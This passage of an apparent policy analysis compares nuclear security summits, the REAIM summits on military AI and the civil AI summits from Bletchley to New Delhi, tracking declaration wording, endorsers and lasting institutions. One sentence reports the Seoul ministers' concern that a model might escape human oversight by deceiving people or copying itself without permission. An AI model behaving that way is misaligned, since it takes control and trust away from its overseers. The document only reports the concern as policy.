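Neakrase counts two countries that have given up all their weapons-usable material since 2016, apparently Ghana and Nigeria, compared with eight in the six years before. The pace slowed partly because the countries most willing to act had already done so. Holgate (2025) describes the remaining holders of civilian highly enriched uranium as unwilling or unable to give it up for political or technical reasons.

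The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) publishes an index of how well countries secure nuclear material and facilities. The 2020 edition showed progress slowing, and the 2023 edition showed declines on several measures, especially among countries with weapons-usable material. Only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had published a progress report in the previous two years, whereas nearly all participants had reported to the 2012 and 2014 summits. The two groups of countries are not the same, but many governments evidently stopped reporting once they no longer had to face their peers.

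The IAEA arranges visits by foreign experts who review a country's nuclear security. It carried out three in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. Roth and Bunn found in early 2020 that the number of visits was holding steady, so visits declined later than the agency's spending did.

Holgate had good reason to defend the summits' legacy, yet in 2025 described nuclear security as in "a phase of regression". Most of the circulars were dormant, and the pledges from the industry summits appeared forgotten. The Trump administration was cutting American programmes, which had provided much of the money and diplomatic pressure behind earlier progress. One country that had hosted a summit had said its focus on nuclear security was over.

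The decline had causes other than the end of the summits. The pandemic interrupted meetings and diverted budgets, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement at the IAEA harder. American spending and the leaders' enthusiasm were already declining before the last summit. More summits might have slowed the decline, but a fifth summit without Russia could not have restored cooperation with the largest holder of nuclear material.

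### What lasted

The material that countries removed is still gone. Ukraine's removal of its highly enriched uranium in 2012 looks more valuable in hindsight, because it emptied the site in Sevastopol before Russia took the city, which would have increased the risk from any uranium left there.

The amended treaty is also still in force. It had 123 parties by December 2019. South Africa, which holds civilian HEU and has often been sceptical of nuclear security initiatives, joined in 2024. The amendment required a conference to review how the treaty was working. Bunn noted in 2016 that some hoped such a conference would become an important part of the system, but by early 2020 the United States and other governments were reluctant to commit to more than one.

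Parties finally met in 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, and adopted a substantive document by consensus. By then the United States had changed its position, and that March it submitted a joint proposal for further conferences. The treaty lets a majority of parties call the next one, so no single government could prevent it. The parties will meet again in 2027.

A binding treaty does not guarantee agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and a regular cycle of conferences, but its review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports. The amended nuclear security treaty has no means of enforcement, but it provides a recurring occasion for governments to discuss nuclear security without a president having to sponsor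 it.

Three of the circulars have remained active, with Belgium and the United States leading work on insider threats, Britain on transport security and Norway on HEU. A symposium on insider threats in March 2024 drew participants from more than 50 countries. That August, the United States submitted a revised text on behalf of 15 governments, including itself, fewer than half of the 36 that had subscribed to the original. The HEU circular invited countries to report on their holdings, but few did. Norway filed a first report in 2019 and Australia in 2020. Hiroshima for Peace, which surveys countries' nuclear policies, found no new reports from the countries it covered in 2021.

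Removals lasted better than these activities because a government has to make the difficult decision only once. Once a reactor uses low-enriched fuel and the HEU has left the country, no further effort is needed, and reversing the decision would mean finding a new supplier. Summits suit such decisions because a single deadline is enough. Guards, training and foreign reviews need money and senior attention every year, and a ministry can cut them without announcing it. As the Lowy Institute points out, the success of security also consists of incidents that did not happen, which makes it hard to defend in a budget.

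Holgate argues that the summits and earlier programmes dealt with many of the risks that governments could eliminate permanently, so a larger share of the remaining risks needs continuous management. If so, the work was becoming harder to sustain just as the summits ended.

One change in behaviour continues without summit pledges. According to Holgate, all new research reactors now run on low-enriched uranium, although no treaty requires it. This is close to internalisation, the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. Reactor designers also have suitable low-enriched fuels, so they give up little by following the norm.

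Governments can still make new material after old material is removed. Iran has produced HEU enriched to 60%, and Holgate sees no credible civilian use for it there. In mid-2025, other governments could not be confident where some 400 kg of Iran's HEU was or how well it was guarded. France has significantly increased its plutonium production, and companies developing new reactors have revived interest in plutonium fuel.

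## Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had each hosted a Nuclear Security Summit, began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023. The summits took place in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. Each ended with a voluntary text, and comparing these texts shows whether governments committed themselves to more over time.

### Beyond autonomous weapons

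In 2021 the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) describes the first REAIM summit as the result of that motion, but the summit had a broader subject. The Government of the Netherlands' call for session proposals, *CFP REAIM 2023* (2022), promised a discussion of military AI in general and left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora", which in practice meant the CCW. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Dutch also wanted to involve people outside government and give states new momentum. By the time of the summit, the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for almost nine years.

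Much military AI falls outside the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. The talks don't cover decision-support software that picks out possible targets but leaves an officer to order the strike, even if the officer has only seconds to decide and cannot check the recommendation. They also don't cover AI in nuclear command, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons. At The Hague, states could discuss both, as well as how armed forces should reorganise to use AI, as Just Security noted in 2024.

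A broader subject also made it easier for opponents of a treaty to take part, because they could discuss responsible use without conceding that any weapon should be illegal. In 2024 South Korea, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and the United States opposed any new binding instrument on autonomous weapons. At least four of them have endorsed a REAIM text.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

About 2,000 people, including company representatives, academics and campaigners, attended the summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. They could choose from some 35 breakout sessions and 20 AI demonstrations, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023), while ministers also met behind closed doors. The Dutch government had negotiated the joint text, the Call to Action, before the summit opened.

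In the REAIM Call to Action (2023), governments invited one another to write national strategies for military AI, train their personnel and exchange good practice. They also recognised that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage". Critics cited by Sweijs and Romansky complained that the Call to Action did not define "responsible AI".

The United States and China both endorsed the text issued at the 2023 REAIM summit. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 endorsing states, while the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra, put the number at more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023). Brazil, India and South Africa supported the summit but not the text, because they were wary of making norms outside the UN. The organisers did not invite Russia to this summit or either of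 the later ones, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Seoul summit, on 9 and 10 September 2024, drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain co-hosted it. Korean companies exhibited military AI in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the exhibitors learned about responsible use and promoted their products to foreign visitors. Some of the industry's participation was therefore marketing.

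A group of 35 countries, including China, agreed on the text of the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) before the Seoul summit. The United States and 60 other states endorsed it, but China did not. The Blueprint is more specific than its predecessor. It identifies uses of AI that deserve particular attention, such as decision support in combat and cyber operations, and encourages states to develop effective legal reviews. It also calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) connects China's refusal with that clause, though China may have objected to other parts of the text. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) warns that the Blueprint will achieve little unless countries put resources into carrying it out.

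Spain held the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned. Officials from 85 countries attended, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. Only 35 countries endorsed the text, Pathways to Action, on the closing day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By July, the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 names, still without the United States or China.

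| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments attending | 57 to 80, depending on the source | 96 | 85 |
| Governments endorsing | 57 to just over 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Not invited |

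Several delegates at the summit blamed the fall on tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments hesitant to sign joint texts (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The list of endorsers fits that explanation, since it lacks Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all depend heavily on American protection against Russia.

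The REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) is also the most practical of the three texts. It covers training before operational use, risk assessments, audit trails, incident reports and crisis communication, and suggests that each state appoint a senior official for responsible AI. The greater detail may have put some governments off. Most of its recommendations begin with firm verbs such as "ensure" or "maintain", but it only invites states and others to follow them "as applicable". Its recommendations on risk assessments and crisis communication are only to consider these measures. It does not require governments to report what they have done.

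### Who answers for a decision

The three texts all deal with human responsibility, so their wording on it is a fair test of whether REAIM changed anything. The CCW's parties had already included the idea in their guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, before REAIM began. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) quotes those principles.

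| Text | Wording | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Human responsibility "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines" | Decisions on the use of weapons systems |
| Call to Action, 2023 | "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | Decisions made when using any military AI |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines" | The use and effects of any military AI |
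| Pathways to Action, 2026 | "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms) bear legal and ethical responsibility" | Actions and omissions throughout a system's life |

The wording on human responsibility became firmer between 2023 and 2026. In The Hague, governments promised only to work towards it. In Seoul they stated it as a rule without exceptions, and in A Coruña they specified who is responsible and for what. But the Seoul version closely resembles what the CCW's parties, including Russia, China and the United States, had agreed by consensus five years earlier. REAIM therefore applied an existing norm to military AI in general, with the support of fewer states.

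If a program wrongly marks a school as a barracks and a commander orders a strike on it, people remain responsible under the 2019 wording for the decision to use the weapon. The 2026 wording also covers any officials who bought the program without testing it and any engineers who failed to record its known errors. Investigators could then trace responsibility through the years before the strike, when people made many of the choices that led to it.

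The wording on human control has become weaker over the same period. The Blueprint calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The 2026 text keeps the call for appropriate involvement and adds that decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, but it no longer mentions human control over force or includes the clause on nuclear weapons. In the CCW, most states were coming to accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", although Bruun and colleagues note that the United States saw it as useful guidance, not a legal requirement.

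One possible reason for the difference is that armed forces already hold commanders responsible for what their units do, so a text that repeats this for AI would require little change. But a requirement that somebody control each use of force could slow down the systems that armed forces are buying for their speed.

### The commission and the American declaration

After the first summit, the Netherlands set up a Global Commission of experts with a two-year mandate to advise governments on military AI. It published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Five months later, the A Coruña summit document drew directly on the report, calling for a "responsible by design" approach from the earliest planning stages.

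In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), Harjani and Liu found only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the summit text: basing military AI on law and ethics, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The text left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. The two included were close to what governments had already accepted, while the other three would have created new law or new institutions.

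RSIS considers the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That reluctance explains why they rejected a binding agreement, but not why the final text left out the voluntary clause from Seoul, which the United States had endorsed. The drafters may have dropped the clause to win over the United States and China, but neither country endorsed the text.

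The United States presented its own text, a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit and completed it in November 2023. By September 2024, 54 states had signed. Just Security judged the declaration more concrete than the Call to Action and more concerned with military operations. Its supporters met in private, where officials could speak more openly than at the UN. But the arrangement relied on American leadership, and by July 2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration, even though many like-minded states had endorsed it. REAIM has been less exposed to a change of government in one country because its host changes each time. Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

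### Taking the subject to the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored two UN resolutions on military AI. The General Assembly adopted the first, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and stresses its "responsible application", which is REAIM's vocabulary. This wording is not independent evidence that the vocabulary had spread, since the same governments were behind REAIM and the resolution. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, point out that the request covered other stakeholders as well as states.

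In December 2025 the Assembly passed the second resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, and set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. China voted in favour, although it had declined to endorse the Blueprint. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

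A separate resolution demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Britain voted against it. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where governments called in the Blueprint for human control over actions connected with a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution differs from the Blueprint in covering whole command systems, but the vote still suggests that at least some governments will accept at a summit what they resist in a UN resolution.

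The United States stayed away from the Geneva talks in June 2026. Most of the states present wanted a permanent UN process, and many favored a working group open to every country. Russia said it could accept a dialogue based on consensus, but called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions. Uninvited governments had made much the same complaint about the Nuclear Security Summits. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes Russia's representative in Geneva as "adamantly opposed" to binding measures, so an invitation to REAIM would probably not have won Russia's support. But leaving Russia out gave it a procedural objection to use against the texts.

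Just Security suggested that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to join a new working group, because each could block any decision it opposed. But the rule would give the new group the same weakness as the CCW.

### Common ground or a distraction?

The votes at the UN are the best evidence REAIM's supporters have. Before 2024 the General Assembly had no item on military AI in general. It now has two resolutions, a report by the Secretary-General and a record of government positions, all of which grew out of a conference organised by two middle-sized countries. Harjani and Liu reject the idea that the UN process drew support away from REAIM, because the same countries sponsored both. The shared sponsorship shows what the sponsors intended, but other governments may still have preferred the UN. China evidently did, and India, Brazil and South Africa had raised the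 question of venue from the start.

In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the REAIM text, but it was the vaguest of the three summit texts. The 2026 text, from A Coruña, made more detailed recommendations, but neither country endorsed it. China voted for the UN resolution, which had nearly four times as many supporters as the A Coruña text but only set up a discussion.

Critics worry that all this activity draws attention away from a binding rule on autonomous weapons. The history gives them some grounds. Parliamentarians in The Hague asked for work on a treaty, and the government organised a summit whose texts do not call for one. Just Security adds a practical concern: states of every size already struggle to staff the many UN working groups, and overlapping forums are unlikely to make a binding instrument easier to reach. Other critics, whom Sweijs and Romansky cite, object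 to new norms altogether because they draw effort away from applying existing humanitarian law. Sweijs and Romansky mention the opposing view that armed forces need norms to work out how that law applies to AI. (Sweijs advises the secretariat of REAIM's commission.)

About half of the governments that endorsed REAIM's latest text, agreed in A Coruña, also support moving towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, which suggests that endorsing REAIM is not generally a way of avoiding a treaty. In September 2025, 42 parties to the CCW declared themselves ready to move towards negotiating an instrument on these weapons, without specifying whether it should be binding. Twenty-two of them, including Austria, Germany and Pakistan, are among the 45 governments that endorsed the A Coruña text. The Netherlands, whose diplomat chaired the CCW's expert group, was also pursuing both routes.

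South Korea, Britain and Japan fit the critics' account better. All three endorsed the A Coruña text and had opposed a new binding instrument in 2024. REAIM may allow such governments to look active while resisting a treaty. But there is little sign that REAIM decided the outcome at the CCW. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result in November 2026 to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Russia has never attended a REAIM summit, and by then the United States had stopped endorsing REAIM's texts.

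The charge that REAIM has not changed conduct is harder to answer. Its wording can affect soldiers only if governments write it into doctrine, rules of engagement or purchasing contracts. The 2026 text recommends this, but endorsers do not have to publish what they change, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of them have done it. Even a new manual would not prove that REAIM had an effect, since the government might have written the same rules without attending a summit.

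Armed forces have continued to use AI in war. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026. The United States had endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint, and its use of Maven did not in itself break either, because both allow AI to inform decisions as long as people remain responsible. Neither specifies how long an officer must spend on a recommendation or what to check. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, describes military AI that proposes or executes strikes in seconds with limited human oversight. A government could use such a system and still claim that its human involvement was "appropriate".

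The audit trails and after-action reviews in the A Coruña text would make that claim easier to check, but governments can still keep the records secret.

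## Government declarations at the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

While REAIM deals with military AI, governments have discussed civil uses at a separate series of four summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The separation is deliberate. A note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the Paris text to civil applications, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

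### How a host runs a summit

As at other invitation-only summits, the host government chooses the guests and manages the drafting of the joint text. The AI series has no secretariat to prepare an agenda or arrange the next meeting, so the host also decides what to discuss and has to persuade another country to host the next summit.

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, but the government did not hold one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates the idea's return to May 2023, when the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, discussed the danger AI might pose to human existence and argued that Britain could lead a summit. In June Sunak announced a summit on frontier AI. AI companies had therefore helped to put a summit about their own products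 on the government's agenda.

China's invitation was the most contentious. Some members of Sunak's party opposed it, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Twenty-seven other countries, including China, and the European Union joined Britain at Bletchley Park. Ministers from all of them met on the first day. On the second, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a separate statement about testing AI models for safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes these as twin tracks, a larger one with China and a smaller one focused on American allies. The Seoul summit kept the same format, with leaders meeting online. France then invited far more widely, and people from over 100 countries came to Paris.

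*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) observes that the main subject of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". France set up five workstreams, only one of which dealt with trust, safety and security; the others covered public goods, jobs, culture and global governance. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as access to computing resources and the use of AI in science. The name has also changed each time, from AI Safety Summit to AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit and AI Impact Summit.

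Officials settle the declarations before the leaders arrive. The EU's members started a written vote on the Paris statement on 5 February 2025 and had all approved it by the next evening, four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). Before the New Delhi summit, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft on 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders' meeting (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The final text is almost identical to that draft. The later changes only corrected spelling and grammar and filled in the list of countries.

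There is no procedure for choosing the next host either. A week after Bletchley, a British ministerial statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would hold the next full one. Hosts have since eased the handover by sharing the work. Britain co-hosted Seoul, and India co-chaired Paris before holding its own summit. Switzerland's turn to host became official only in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates has also announced that it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but this was still unconfirmed in April 2026, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

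Velasco and colleagues proposed a more permanent structure but saw some merit in the loose one. A government that can shape a summit to suit itself has good reason to put its prestige behind the event, and its negotiators can use the summit's visibility to get commitments from others. But no host has to follow up on what governments promised at the previous summit.

### The four texts side by side

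Leaders and ministers signed separate texts in Seoul. The table uses the ministers' statement, which was longer and had more signatories.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
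| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Severe risks | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", with two kinds described | None; mentions only "risks of AI to information integrity" | None; mentions "potential security aspects" |
| Most specific undertaking | Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Build a network of observatories on AI and jobs | None; "takes note" of voluntary projects |
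| Follow-up | Meet again in 2024 | Proposals due before the Paris summit | Other AI conferences in 2025 | "continued cooperation" |

Sources differ slightly on the totals. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 names for Paris, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. For New Delhi, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU within days of the summit, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 92 names. Governments probably kept joining after the summit, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text almost a year late.

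At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, "either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and losing control of systems that do not follow human intent. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) places few demands on its signatories, who resolved to cooperate and to act "as appropriate". But Ritchie and colleagues call it the first joint commitment on global AI risk from all the leading AI nations, and the United States and China agreed on the same description of the danger.

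The Seoul ministers were more precise. The texts in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describe two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to define these dangerous capabilities and identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe without safeguards. Thresholds matter because governments can tie responses to them, such as extra testing or a delayed release.

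The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the thresholds as a main result of the summit. Ministers expressed only an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but this was the easiest promise to check in any of the four declarations because it had a specific subject and date.

The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had agreed in Seoul to develop proposals for them, 21 signed the statement, including France. They praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not report what they had done about their own. Some governments may have worked on thresholds in other forums. But the summit series had no progress reports like those at the Nuclear Security Summits, so governments did not have to explain publicly why the proposals were missing.

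Governments dropped the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" from the 2026 New Delhi declaration. They noted that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important, which seems to faintly echo the 2023 Bletchley declaration, where they had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Although the projects were voluntary, governments mostly took note of them and did not promise to join.

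### Did weaker wording win more support?

Declarations seem to have drawn more support when the summits did not deal directly with severe risks. Fewer than 30 countries endorsed the declaration at each of the two summits that did, compared with 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Iran and Israel, so its contents must have been easy to accept.

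But the guest list grew over the same period. A country that was not invited to Bletchley could not endorse the declaration there, even if it worried about catastrophic harm. Every country represented at Bletchley endorsed that declaration, while many of those represented in Paris did not endorse the Paris one. One way to allow for these differences is to count how many of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text also endorsed each later one.

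| Summit | All countries endorsing | Of the 28 Bletchley countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park | 28 | 28 |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 | 25 |
| Paris | 58 | 22 |
| New Delhi | 90 | 26 |

Within this group, support never returned to its original level. Brazil, China and Ireland did not support the Seoul text, which was the most detailed on safety. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United States and Britain did not support the much less detailed Paris text. ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The Paris text had no strict language on severe risks, so such language can hardly have been the obstacle.

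All of those six except Turkey endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Some of the content dropped by then had little to do with safety. The Paris statement mentions human rights, gender equality and avoiding market concentration, and it reaffirms support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. The New Delhi text contains none of this and refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". That wording suited the American government, which had opposed a "global governance regime" for military AI at the UN two months earlier. Britain's reasons for endorsing the declaration are less clear.

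The number of supporters rose as the safety content fell, but the figures don't show that safety language had deterred countries. India wanted as many endorsers as possible. A host with that aim, much like the chair of a consensus negotiation, has to drop anything an important government dislikes, whether it concerns biological weapons or gender equality. India might have kept a sentence on catastrophic harm without losing many signatures, since 26 of its endorsers had accepted one in 2023. But the governments in Washington and London had changed, and the new ones might not have agreed.

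### The safety report and the institutes

Two products of the early summits have lasted longer than the declaration language that created them. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report on what the most capable models can do and what risks they pose. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. The countries at the summit welcomed the plan, and their representatives formed an advisory panel.

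Bengio's team published an interim version for the Seoul summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, with contributions from more than 90 experts. A second edition followed in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. The summits gave the writers a deadline and an audience of ministers, but the ministers did not have to use the findings, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration refers to the report.

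The second product is the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain launched the first at Bletchley, and the United States set up its own at about the same time. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to link such institutes. They hoped to make testing methods compatible and share information about models and safety incidents. By early 2025 the network had ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU's AI Office.

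The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes have from theirs, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members still compare methods of evaluating advanced models and have run joint tests, including tests of AI agents and of how models behave in different languages. This work depends more on trust among technical staff than on leaders' signatures, which may be why it has continued despite the change of subject at the summits.

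China was not in the network of institutes in early 2025, and Velasco and colleagues warned that it might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on them. More countries have joined the declarations over time, but much of the technical work has stayed within a small group made up mostly of American allies.

### What governments were already doing

The British institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Sunak's government announced £100 million for it early in 2023, mainly to strengthen British industry. In June, the month in which Sunak announced the summit, the government turned the taskforce towards safety and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. It became the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. The money and many of the plans therefore came before the summit, which provided a launch date and probably some of the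 pressure to have something to launch.

It was still a real institution. Ritchie and colleagues report that its budget was much larger than those of its American and European counterparts, and that it hired impressive staff from leading AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Anthropic submits models to the institute and has an interest in good relations with it, but would also have noticed if the tests were a formality.

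The clearest American announcement was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the Bletchley summit. It required companies developing models more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites the order as an example of how a summit can serve as a "hook" for national announcements. The order covered so many parts of the American government that it must have taken months to prepare, so the summit is more likely to have influenced its timing than its content. A leader can time such a measure to impress a summit's guests, but its survival depends on domestic politics, and President Trump revoked this order in January 2025.

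The science report is the strongest evidence that the summits themselves had an effect. Britain created it for the series, and it is hard to see which government would have commissioned a joint international assessment in late 2023 without a summit at which to present it. The summits were only partly responsible for the network of institutes. Several members would have set up institutes anyway, since companies were releasing powerful models that officials did not know how to test. But the leaders who met for the Seoul summit gave the institutes a mandate to work together before most of them were fully staffed.

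None of the four declarations required a government to change a law or a budget. Their effects on national policy are hard to separate from other influences, as were those of the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity. A government that published an AI policy after the Bletchley summit may have been responding to ChatGPT, its own voters or neighbouring countries.

### Campaigners and smaller countries

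Hickok and colleagues found that the summits became more accessible over time to people from outside government and industry, though unevenly. They were writing for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics. Few civil society groups took part at Bletchley. France gave them places on a steering committee and in working groups, whose influence varied, but restricted their access to the main summit. India went furthest, accrediting events by outside groups, putting some of their sessions on the official programme and opening the summit to the general public. Over 400 people attended one side event that the Initiative helped to organise.

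On the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, heads of state and senior executives attended, but civil society groups were not allowed in. Hickok and colleagues call this pattern a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite campaigners and academics to speak on more and more panels but keep them out of agenda-setting and decisions. The draft that reached Brussels on 10 February supports their complaint, because most of the panels met too late to influence the text.

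The paper was written by people who run the kind of events it wants governments to take more seriously, so they have a stake in the argument. But its factual point is easy to check, because none of the summits has published a procedure for turning outside comments into changes to the text. The paper also points out that nobody tracks whether governments keep their promises, which leaves campaigners without the monitoring role they have had on landmines.

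Influence is possible earlier in the process. In November 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University brought more than 45 experts together in San Francisco to write a research agenda on safety and openness in AI. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), which presents the results, the agenda "informed relevant parts" of the Paris summit. The Paris statement does favour open AI models, meaning models that others can inspect and adapt. But the claim of influence is the organisers' own, and the French government may have preferred open models anyway. Mozilla and Columbia had made a similar case in an open letter with more than 1,800 signatories at the time of the Bletchley summit, but the Bletchley text does not mention openness in that sense. The influence of such efforts seems to depend heavily on whether the host government already agrees with them.

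Smaller countries have been more successful at getting invited to the summits than at shaping commitments. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended Bletchley, but the leaders' track in Seoul, a smaller gathering, had no African or Latin American member. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) noted that India made inclusion the centre of its summit, the first of the series in the Global South. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, presented the New Delhi Declaration as a victory for "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation, and cited the number of endorsements.

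This case has some merit. For countries such as Fiji and Bhutan, which both endorsed the declaration, getting affordable computing power and trained staff is a more immediate problem than the behaviour of a model developed in California. Earlier summits had treated such concerns as secondary. Hickok and colleagues, who criticise much else, credit India with making them prominent.

But the declaration gives these countries very little. On access, governments recognised the "importance" of affordable AI resources and took note of a charter that is "voluntary and non-binding". In the text, no country promised money, computing time or training places. Hickok and colleagues warn that without more independence, poorer countries may end up renting their AI models from large technology companies. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on India's list.

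### Pageantry, or a useful habit

Csernatoni (2024) gave the harshest verdict on the series in October 2024, after two of the four summits. *The AI Governance Arms Race* described "AI summit pageantry", in which leaders gather with great publicity and produce symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. She objected that governments and companies can pick whichever of the many non-binding texts suit them, and that the display of activity hides the absence of enforceable rules. She expected the Paris summit to push safety aside in favour of economic growth.

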